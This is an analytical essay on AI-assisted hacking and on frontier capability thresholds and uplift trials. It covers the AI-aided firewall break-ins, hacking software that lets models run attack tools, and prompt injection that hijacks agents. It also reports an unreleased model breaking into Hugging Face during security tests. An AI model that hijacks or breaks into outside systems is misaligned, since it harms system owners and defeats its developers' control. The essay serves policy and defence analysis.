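Many attackers can break in without exploiting a software flaw. Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, one person or a small group broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* reports no sign that the attacker used a flaw in the firewalls. The firewalls had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login step.

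AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium. AI wrote step-by-step attack plans and most of the attacker's tools. AWS thinks a campaign on this scale would previously have taken a larger and much more skilled team.

The same attacker mostly failed at anything harder. The attacker wrote in their notes that targets had already patched several known flaws in other products, or that the flaws didn't apply. When an exploit didn't work, the attacker couldn't repair it and usually moved on to an easier victim. A better model might have made no difference to the 600 firewalls with weak passwords, but it could have helped the attacker break into some of the networks they gave up on.

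The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, which AWS doesn't name. The campaign is good evidence that a person with little skill can carry out this kind of attack. It is weaker evidence that a weak model is enough, because the services may have run on frontier models. Still, a short program can try common passwords on thousands of login pages, and criminals were doing this long before language models existed.

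Frontier models also take the easy way into a system when there is one, such as an exposed password, and their extra skill is of little use there. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems during security tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them used basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

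By the autumn, attackers had tools that needed less human help. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the software used in these attacks, which lets a model run hacking tools and react to the results. Developers built it for authorised tests. Attackers reportedly used the most prominent example, Artex, against the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

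The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The attackers benefit from software that works fast, searches thoroughly, learns from its failures at once and costs little to run. They can now find an organisation's forgotten old key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

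This fits a saturated attack whose cost has fallen. Once somebody finds the forgotten key, it opens the door as well for a weak model as for a strong one, but cheap software can check many more doors. However, the NCSC was comparing the software with human attackers who don't have it, so it did not measure how much worse the software would perform with a weaker model.

### Moving through the network

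After getting past the firewall, the attacker in AWS's report copied the complete database of employees' login details at several organisations. The attacker also targeted backup systems, which criminals often try to disable before they encrypt a company's files and demand a ransom. The attacker relied mainly on free tools that professional security testers also use. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a full description of a victim's network, including passwords, and asked how to get further into it.

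So an unskilled person with commercial AI can break into a weakly defended network. On harder networks, the best models do better than the rest. The UK's AI Security Institute builds simulated networks in which a model has to get from one machine to the next on its own. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of them in 3 of 10 attempts, and that no other model completed it. In similar tests by the company Irregular, Mythos Preview finished 29% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.8 finished 17%, and Gemini 3 Pro finished none.

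Gaps like these probably arise because the chances of success at each step multiply, as in the bank theft described earlier. Over ten steps, a model that completes each one with probability 0.9 gets through the whole network 35% of the time. A model with a 0.7 probability per step gets through less than 3% of the time, unless it can retry failed steps.

Even Mythos Preview had limits in the spring. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites the Institute's finding that the model could take over a simulated company network if the network was "small, weakly defended and vulnerable". By December 1, two models had solved the Institute's hardest network, although its designers had planted no flaw in it, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their systems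 to the internet.

That December warning came a week after the NCSC's statement about familiar weaknesses, but the two are compatible. The November statement described what attackers were already doing, often with cheap tools, while the warning was about what the best models could do in a test. Organisations that fix their passwords and install patches will stop most of the attacks that the NCSC saw in the autumn. The remaining attackers may be those whom a frontier model would help.

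### Which model did the attackers use?

Incident reports rarely show whether an attack needed a frontier model. AWS knew that an attacker had used AI because the attacker left plans, stolen data and program code on an unprotected server. Parts of the code also had faults typical of AI-written programs, such as comments that only repeated a function's name. A more careful attacker would have hidden the files, and a better model might have written code without those faults. The cases investigators can describe in detail are therefore likely to involve careless attackers.

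An AI company can see which of its own models an attacker uses, but not which other models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that skilled attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid this monitoring. A company's misuse reports can't show how often criminals choose an open-weight model instead, because no company monitors the criminals' own computers.

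The NCSC's statement is ambiguous for a similar reason. The NCSC lists "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" as a cause of the rise. An API reseller uses somebody else's account to give customers access to commercial models, which can include the most capable ones on sale. Nobody can work out what share of the attacks weak models carried out without knowing how the attacks divide between open models and resellers.

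Reported incidents also leave out successful attacks that nobody notices. The NCSC says that the new hacking software is easy to detect because it is noisy, and warns that later versions may not be. An attacker who uses one reliable exploit on one valuable victim makes much less noise. Cheng and colleagues describe an exploit by Mythos Preview that worked almost every time, whereas the published exploits for the same flaw depended on luck. They note that real attackers may get only one try. If anyone is using a frontier model this way, the victims may not find out for months. Reported incidents therefore probably overstate how much hacking depends on weak passwords and cheap tools.

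### The patches of October 2026

The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. The kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most web servers. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws.

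Horne credited AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. But a count of patches doesn't show which models found the flaws, how many of them a cheap model could have found, or how many an attacker could use. Frontier models, cheap scanners and bigger budgets could all have contributed. There is also no public record of which models, if any, have built exploits for October's flaws.

The flood of new flaws did not soon lead to more break-ins, which suggests that finding flaws was not the only thing holding attackers back. Defenders may have found most of these flaws first and fixed them. Exploits for well-defended software may also have remained hard to build, as the ExploitBench results from May suggest. Or attackers may not have needed new flaws because they could still use weak passwords and old ones.

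The patches could still help attackers, because they show where the flaws are in copies that haven't been updated. In the ExploitBench tests, three cheap open-weight models that were given the patch could trigger some of the flaws but exploit none. Less well-defended programs should be easier to exploit, and newer open-weight models are better at exploiting flaws. An organisation that takes months to install October's patches risks a cheap model becoming able to exploit the flaws in the meantime.

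## What do capability thresholds count, and what do they leave out?

Capability thresholds are based on how much a new model could help someone cause a catastrophe. They leave out most phishing, prompt injection and break-ins through weak passwords. Companies left some of these harms out on purpose, for good reasons, but other gaps should worry even people who care only about catastrophes.

### From a feared harm to a safeguard

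To set a threshold, a company names a harm it wants to prevent, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity. It works out what stops attackers today and describes the ability that would get them past that obstacle, such as finding and exploiting zero-days without expert help. Before releasing a new model, the company tests whether the model has that ability. If it does, the company has to hold the model back until it has added good enough safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests.

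The Frontier Model Forum describes this as two thresholds in sequence. A model that crosses the first could enable extreme harm if the company released it without safeguards. The second determines whether the model is safe enough to release with its safeguards in place. Under this if-then structure, companies don't have to build expensive safeguards years too early, but they do have to decide in advance when they will need them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without such thresholds, decisions about safety may become ad hoc.

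On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its model Astra had reached Critical, its highest level for hacking. It based this on internal tests and expert opinions. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

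The testing step depends heavily on judgement. Companies may give a model hacking puzzles, have it attack a simulated network, or compare how well people do with and without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, no single test is likely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it isn't clear which combination would. Simulated networks usually have no defenders, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Many thresholds also depend on whether a model gives "significant" or "material" help but don't define either word, so two companies could test the same model and reach different conclusions.

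Some thresholds start from an outcome instead of an ability. The company describes a disaster and the ways an attacker might bring it about, and then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them, in the words of the Frontier Model Forum. Taken literally, this test can never catch a saturated attack such as the parcel email, however much damage the attack does, because some other model will always do nearly as well. (Much depends on what a company compares the new model with, which is a problem for uplift studies too.)

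### Three companies' thresholds for hacking

The three leading American developers set quite different capability thresholds. The wording for OpenAI and Google DeepMind comes from the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 record, and the entry for Anthropic is from the version of its policy that took effect in July.

| Company | Level | What the model must be able to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | None | The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks |
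| OpenAI | High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" |
| OpenAI | Critical | It builds zero-day exploits "in many hardened real world critical systems without human intervention" |
| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | It gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns AI that automates research. In January, the Forum still listed an Anthropic entry about "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February.

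The rewrite also changed what a threshold commits Anthropic to. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy tied each level of ability to required protections, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The thresholds now belong to a set of recommendations for the whole industry, listed alongside Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

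Anthropic still takes hacking into account, despite the missing threshold. It kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's ability to build exploits, and Anthropic (2026) notes in its log of changes that it remains free to pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. It also deals with legal definitions of catastrophic risk in separate documents. But outsiders can't use the main policy to check whether a model that is very good at hacking has crossed a threshold, because the policy doesn't set one for hacking.

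OpenAI's two levels come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, or Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A forum post about this version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the High level was vague and that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated anything. The post also called the Critical level "extremely high", and Astra reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published this version of the framework.

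That wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The break-in happened during OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, for which it had reduced the models' safeguards. Testing can therefore cause some of the harm that thresholds are meant to prevent.

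Google DeepMind's threshold describes a result without specifying which abilities would produce it, so it leaves the most room for judgement. It is also the only one of the three that mentions expected harm, which in principle adds up over many attacks. But the words "high impact" probably exclude ordinary phishing.

### Counting computation

Laws have mostly used compute thresholds instead. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). Its developer then has to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning.

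OpenAI keeps the two kinds of trigger in separate documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is for complying with such laws, depends on the legal compute thresholds, while the Preparedness Framework does not.

Under SB 53, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Its developer still counts as a frontier developer if it has trained a model above that threshold, but it doesn't have to publish, for the smaller model, the report that the law requires with each new frontier model.

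A fixed compute threshold also misses more capable models each year, as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation. An example in Anthropic's policy assumes a threefold gain in efficiency. If that gain recurred every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Models with that ability would then fall below both legal thresholds.

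The Frontier Model Forum considers compute thresholds useful at best as a first filter, partly because they also include large models that can do nothing dangerous. It suggests using them to decide which models to test more closely. This saves work, but small models that fall below the threshold don't get the closer testing.

### Harms that are too small one at a time

Companies chose to leave most ordinary crime out of their capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum reserves safety frameworks mainly for sudden or irreversible harms on a very large scale, with economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

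Phishing is plausible and measurable, but it isn't novel, and a single stolen password is rarely a disaster. At the $136 per theft that Heiding and colleagues assumed, it would take more than 73 million thefts to cause $10 billion in damage. An injection that makes an assistant delete somebody's email is newer, but no more severe. The break-ins at 600 firewalls come closer to being severe, since the attacker copied whole databases of login details, but the damage was probably still far below tens of billions of dollars.

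Some companies do mention smaller crimes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft's framework rates models Medium if they help unskilled attackers with "low-level spoofing, phishing, or social engineering". Nearly every current model would presumably get at least that rating, so it barely distinguishes them. Microsoft reserves its High rating for models that help with "highly disruptive or destructive" attacks.

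### Harms that add up

Total harm is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed and the average loss from each success. Testing a model in a laboratory gives some idea of the success rate, but little idea of how many people will use the model to attack, or how often. Suppose a new model raises the success rate of a phishing email from 10% to 11%, but cuts the cost of each email enough that criminals send ten times as many. The harm rises elevenfold, but a test of how well the model deceives people would show an improvement of one percentage point.

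OpenAI's High level partly covers this, since it includes models that remove obstacles to attacking on a larger scale. But the number of attacks can also grow without any model gaining a new ability. A company may cut its prices, or someone may publish free software that lets existing models run hacking tools, as happened with Artex. Neither event is the release of a new model, so developers would not normally repeat their tests in response.

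The total damage from a prompt injection depends less on the attacker's model than on how many agents read the tampered page. Injected text that hijacks 1% of the agents that read it does a hundred times as much damage when a million agents visit the page as when 10,000 do, with no extra work by the attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum says it is an open question how to weigh a model that gives a little help to a great many novices against one that lets a single attacker do enormous damage. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A million separate thefts using the same model would be unlikely to qualify, even if the losses added up to more than $1 billion.

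A threshold can cover the total harm from many attacks. One of Meta's three cyber thresholds is "widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" through long-running, large-scale fraud and scams. However, the Frontier Model Forum notes that Meta counts only outcomes that attackers couldn't achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. The threshold would therefore leave out a wave of scams that older models could run just as well.

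### Targets that are easy to attack

Several thresholds apply only to attacks on well-defended systems. OpenAI's thresholds refer to "hardened" or "reasonably hardened" targets. One of Meta's requires the model to take over a company network that follows best practice, such as up-to-date patches and a second login step. The 600 firewalls had weak passwords and no second login step, so breaking into them would not count toward these thresholds, no matter how many were breached.

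Testing models only on well-defended targets makes sense as a measure of skill, because a short program can guess a weak password, but it is a worse measure of harm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 organisations have weak passwords and the other 900 are well defended. A cheap hacking tool gets into 90 of the 100 and none of the 900. A frontier model gets into the same 90, plus 180 of the well-defended organisations. In a test on only the well-defended organisations, the cheap tool would score zero and the frontier model 20%. Neither score would include the 90 organisations that both can break into.

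Those 90 could include a hospital or a water company. A threshold limited to hardened targets rests on the assumption that anything important enough to cause a catastrophe is also well defended, and there is little reason to believe that. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* listed "insecure software and weak access controls" among problems that have persisted for decades. Not every framework relies on this assumption. Microsoft's High level covers serious attacks on critical infrastructure without requiring it to be well defended, and Google DeepMind's wording doesn't mention defences.

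It is also unclear what counts as a hardened target. The Frontier Model Forum finds little agreement on which security measures are best practice. If companies expect better defences each year, a model will have to be more capable each year to cross the same threshold, even if most real organisations haven't improved theirs.

For prompt injection, the easy target may be the model under review. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection in its robustness chapter, next to jailbreaks, and assesses dangerous capabilities in a separate chapter. None of the cyber thresholds that the Forum collected from its six members concerns how easily an outsider can hijack the model, so without crossing any of them, a company could release an agent that obeys almost any instruction it reads on a web page. Developers do test and train their models against injection, but those thresholds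 don't define what result is too poor for release.

Phishing has no equivalent, since no AI company controls how carefully people read their email.

### Models already in circulation

Thresholds normally apply to a developer's new models, but every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a report on the risks of all the models it currently offers to the public, including older ones. It also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk, even if Anthropic adds little to that risk because of other companies' models. But no one can withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

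Small models also fall well below the compute thresholds. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training text. A model with 14 billion parameters, the largest size that Czybik and colleagues used for spear phishing, would therefore take about 1.3 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is about an eighth of the EU's threshold and an eightieth of California's. Lowering either threshold enough to cover such models would also cover many harmless ones.

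Anyone can also keep using DeepSeek V3.1, one of the models that Chen and colleagues used to revise injections, no matter what tests its successors have to pass. An attacker can guess weak passwords without a model.

OpenAI seems to accept that holding back a model only delays attackers. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to repair their systems before attackers everywhere have the same abilities. This is a good argument for thresholds on building exploits, where the best models were well ahead of cheap ones in the spring of 2026. It no longer applies to generic phishing, because attackers everywhere have had the AI abilities they need for that for some time.

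### Can a model be capable without being dangerous?

Capability tests can also exaggerate a risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that after showing what a model can do, assessors must also estimate how often attackers will use the ability and how much damage they will do with it. They expect attackers to adopt AI if it cuts costs, lets them attack more people at once, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

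Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. If writing emails had been what held phishers back, attacks should have risen sharply after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit organisation, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what held phishers back, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt AI.

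They also tested three models from 2024 or earlier on 100 technical questions of the kind an attacker might ask. Because the questions didn't mention a criminal purpose, the models answered at least 90% of them. The same models had complied with only 8% to 34% of the openly malicious requests in an existing set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 answered a little over half of the new questions correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered a third correctly.

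Despite these results, Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. Help from the models sped up known techniques a little, but attackers still had to know what to ask. It didn't make attacks much cheaper or let complete beginners carry out a whole attack.

The paper's argument still holds, but its conclusion about this kind of help is out of date. In November 2026, the NCSC reported a rise in attacks. The hacking software behind that rise is cheap and fast, and takes less skill than asking a chatbot the right questions, so it meets most of the paper's conditions for wide adoption. A test of the newest model's skill wouldn't have revealed the spread of this software or the phishers' shortage of free web addresses.

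Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider the objection that, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, researchers should test for as many as possible and treat the results as an early warning. They reply that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is a fair defence of thresholds for new kinds of attack, but an early warning is much less useful for an attack that is already common.

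### The case for narrow thresholds

Defenders can reply that capability thresholds were never meant for ordinary crime. Holding back a useful model before it has harmed anyone is drastic, and makes most sense when the harm would be too large or sudden to repair afterwards, as with a biological weapon. Society can deal with smaller harms as they appear. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that small-scale misuse will probably be discovered before large-scale misuse is, and that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers.

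A threshold low enough to cover phishing would also cover nearly every model, so it would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Every small developer would have to run tests whose results everyone already knew. Anthropic wants any system of outside review to "spare smaller AI developers from unnecessary compliance burden", but this threshold would add to that burden. The people who test models for biological weapons capabilities would also have less time for that work.

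A safety framework doesn't have to address every harm. Anthropic writes that its safety policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", and that the company addresses other harms through its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its models, and through research on how AI affects society.

This reply is convincing for harms that are small and stay small. Keeping a new model off the market because it can write a scam email about a parcel would deprive honest users of a great deal and barely inconvenience a criminal.

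The argument that society can correct small harms later is weakest for open-weight models already in circulation. A usage policy has little force over someone running a downloaded copy on a private computer. The developer can't withdraw that copy once misuse comes to light, and other companies can't fairly be blamed for failing to recall a model that isn't theirs. Releasing an open-weight model is therefore irreversible, even when the model is below every capability threshold.

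The reply doesn't address harms that add up. If tens of billions of dollars in damage justifies special precautions, it shouldn't matter whether the damage comes from one attack or from 73 million thefts. Counting such harm wouldn't mean restricting every model that can write an email, because a threshold can refer to total damage, as Meta's does.

A threshold limited to hardened systems also fails for important targets that are poorly defended. An attacker who guesses a password can shut down a hospital as completely as one who uses a zero-day. If many hospitals are that easy to break into, the threshold can miss the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Adding such targets to the tests wouldn't be enough, though, because most models that can run a hacking tool might pass, and the threshold would again catch nearly every model.

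That difficulty doesn't arise with prompt injection if the threshold applies to the model being attacked. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested varied widely in how well they resisted the same attacks, so a limit on how easily outsiders can hijack an agent would flag only some of them. Developers can test for this before release.

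## What does an uplift study show when attackers already succeed without the new model?

Many capability thresholds depend on how much uplift a model gives an attacker, and the most direct way to measure that is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit volunteers, randomly assign each one either the model or only the baseline, and give everyone the same task. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more able volunteers all end up in one group. If the scorers don't know who had the model, they can't favour either group.

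The uplift a study measures can depend heavily on its baseline. Suppose 40% of attackers succeed at a task without AI, 90% succeed with an old model and 92% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 52 percentage points over no AI, but only 2 points over the old model. A company deciding whether to hold back the new model needs the 2-point figure, because attackers who can't get the new model will use the old one. The 52-point figure is the one a government needs if it wants to know how much danger AI has added.

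The 2-point gap is also much harder to detect. The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. For 90% against 92%, this comes to about 3,200 people per group. For 40% against 92%, about a dozen per group are enough. A small trial that compares a new model with a good old one will therefore usually find no significant uplift, whether or not there is any.

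### Three reasons for finding nothing

A trial with no uplift may mean that the model is useless, that the task is so easy that people succeed anyway, or that the baseline already contains the help. Some invented success rates show how to tell these apart:

| Explanation | Internet only | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The models are useless | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| The task is too easy | 95% | 95% | 95% |
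| The old model already gives the help | 40% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers need all three groups to see how much each model helps. If they compared only the two models, they would find no difference in any row, and could easily confuse tasks that are easy without any model with tasks that the old model has made easy. If they compared only the new model with the internet, they would find a 50-point uplift in the last row but wouldn't know that the old model had already provided it.

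If neither model helps attackers, there is no reason to withhold either. If the task is too easy, the researchers should set a harder one or measure how long people take. If the old model already provides the help, AI has made attackers far more successful, but withholding the new model won't undo that.

A task can also be too hard. When hardly anyone in any group finishes it, the models look useless even if they helped people get through most of the steps. The largest public laboratory trial in biology had this problem.

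### Too hard for almost everyone

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial that the research group Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers let 76 of them use the internet but blocked AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

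Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is weak evidence that AI was no help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

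The cell-growing task was much better suited to a trial because 55.3% of people succeeded without AI, leaving room for both improvement and decline. With AI, 68.8% succeeded. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), even in a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. By the formula above, reliably detecting a gap of that size requires about 200 people per group. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant (79.7% with AI, 62.5% without), but excluding dropouts can make the groups less comparable.

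Partial progress gives a clearer sign that AI helped. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. They put the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. They also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This combined estimate deserves less weight than a planned analysis because they ran it only after seeing how few people had finished.

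The work was difficult, but the models were also part of the problem, and in one task they often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what to do with your hands. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. But 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture, and more practised users might have got more help from the models.

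The trial had no group with an older model, so it measures what AI as a whole added to internet access in mid-2025. It can't show what a new release adds beyond the previous one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since both models and their users are improving. The models in the trial are now well over a year old.

### Trials on a screen

Trials done entirely on a computer have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered biology questions, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background did programming tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), which lists both computer-based and laboratory trials, reports that AI made these 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate.

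The ratio depends heavily on how well people do without AI. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 4.16 on the computer tasks was possible only if people without AI averaged less than about 24%. In the cell-growing task, AI multiplied the success rate by 1.25, but 55.3% succeeded without AI, so the ratio would have been 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The computer tasks therefore left much more room for a large ratio, regardless of how useful the models were.

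In a trial on the same list, Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53 and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 1.70. If both ratios used the same comparison group, Opus 4's uplift over Sonnet 4 would be about 1.5, so 2.53 would be too high an estimate for someone who already had Sonnet 4.

Hong and colleagues point out that earlier biology trials mostly tested planning and finding information. These included the 2024 studies by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND. RAND compared 15 teams, some with the web alone and some with AI as well, and found no significant difference (P = 0.64). With 15 teams split as evenly as possible, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the typical AI team outscores more than nine in ten of the web-only teams. The result is therefore compatible with either a useful or a useless model. The P value also can't distinguish a ceiling, where all the teams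 do well, from a floor, where they all do badly.

Human trials in cybersecurity can provide even weaker evidence. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes one beginner who spent almost a year learning to use CAI, free software that lets an AI model run hacking tools. The beginner then attempted a reconstruction of a hacking competition, to compare the result with those of the previous year's 29 contestants. The study may show how a beginner learns, but it can't measure uplift, because it had no randomly assigned comparison group and we can't tell how this beginner would have done without CAI.

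Researchers running a proper trial of this kind would also have to decide what the comparison group may use. If that group had only a search engine, a new model with hacking tools would probably provide a large uplift. If it had the same tools with an open-weight model, the uplift might be close to zero against targets with weak passwords but still large against well-defended software. To measure both, researchers would have to include both kinds of target, since the result for one doesn't predict the result for the other.

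Running experiments and interpreting the results can also take weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), and AI systems change too quickly for any trial to be a lasting measurement of what they add. Two of the companies in the Active Site trial released new models while it was running, and the results came out six months after it ended. By the time results are published, other people may well be using the model that the trial tested as new, which makes it part of their baseline.

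### A baseline that moves

Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase in attackers' success rate, while comparing every model with the same fixed baseline reveals it. Suppose the success rate starts at 40% and each of five releases adds 4 percentage points. No release crosses a 10-point threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third does when compared with the original 40%, because the rate has then reached 52%.

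A fixed baseline also makes the increase easier to detect. By the same formula, a trial needs about 2,400 people per group to detect a rise from 40% to 44%, but fewer than 100 to detect the full rise from 40% to 60%. With a moving baseline, a company could run five trials, find no significant increase in any of them, and miss a total rise of 20 points.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI rates a model High if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. This baseline stays fixed, so it doesn't include help from later models. For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024.

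OpenAI's definition of the High level for hacking doesn't set a baseline date. A model reaches High by removing "existing bottlenecks", and it isn't clear whether a bottleneck still counts as existing once an earlier model has removed it. OpenAI does give 2021 as an example date when it explains which kinds of danger, including hacking, are new enough to track. But that date isn't part of the test for whether a particular model reaches High.

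Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical or biological weapon includes some AI in its baseline. It compares what a team could do using the model with what the team could do in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. This comparison excludes any help those models already gave but counts help from every later model. Anthropic doesn't give a baseline date for its threshold on known weapons.

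A fixed date's main advantage is that small increases can't disappear, but the comparison gets harder to make each year. Active Site had to block the AI summaries in search results, and four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. People who have used AI for years may also have learned things from it that they can't unlearn for a trial. A fixed threshold also eventually stops distinguishing new models. Once one model crosses it, nearly every later one will, including models that add nothing to what attackers can already do.

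A moving baseline avoids those problems and lets a company measure what its next decision will change, but not how much risk has built up. Companies could publish both figures, and a single trial with three groups would produce them.

### When a rival releases first

Other companies' models can also affect which safeguards a developer uses once its own model crosses a threshold. All three leading American companies allow themselves to take their rivals into account.

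OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other company's. When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk".

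Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company consider other public models when it decides whether its own model is safe enough to release. Google reasons that its release probably adds little risk if those models are about as capable and have few safeguards. It also weighs other factors, such as how well the safeguards work and how often similar harm has happened. The passage that allows this argument doesn't require Google to disclose when it uses it, or to keep its safeguards stronger than anyone else's.

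Anthropic sets more requirements for using the same argument. If it believes that AI poses a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a report comparing its models and safeguards with its rivals'. It must also explain how much the argument affected its decision, what good the models do, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the report.

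Anthropic also promises that if it is clearly ahead of all its rivals, it will delay a model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control. This promise applies only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, so it would not cover a model that was far ahead only at hacking.

These clauses make sense when attackers actually have an equally good model without safeguards. Extra filters on a second model then annoy honest users, while attackers use the model without them. In its review of Anthropic's policy, GovAI adds that it is better for a company to be honest about such constraints than to leave in place promises it won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

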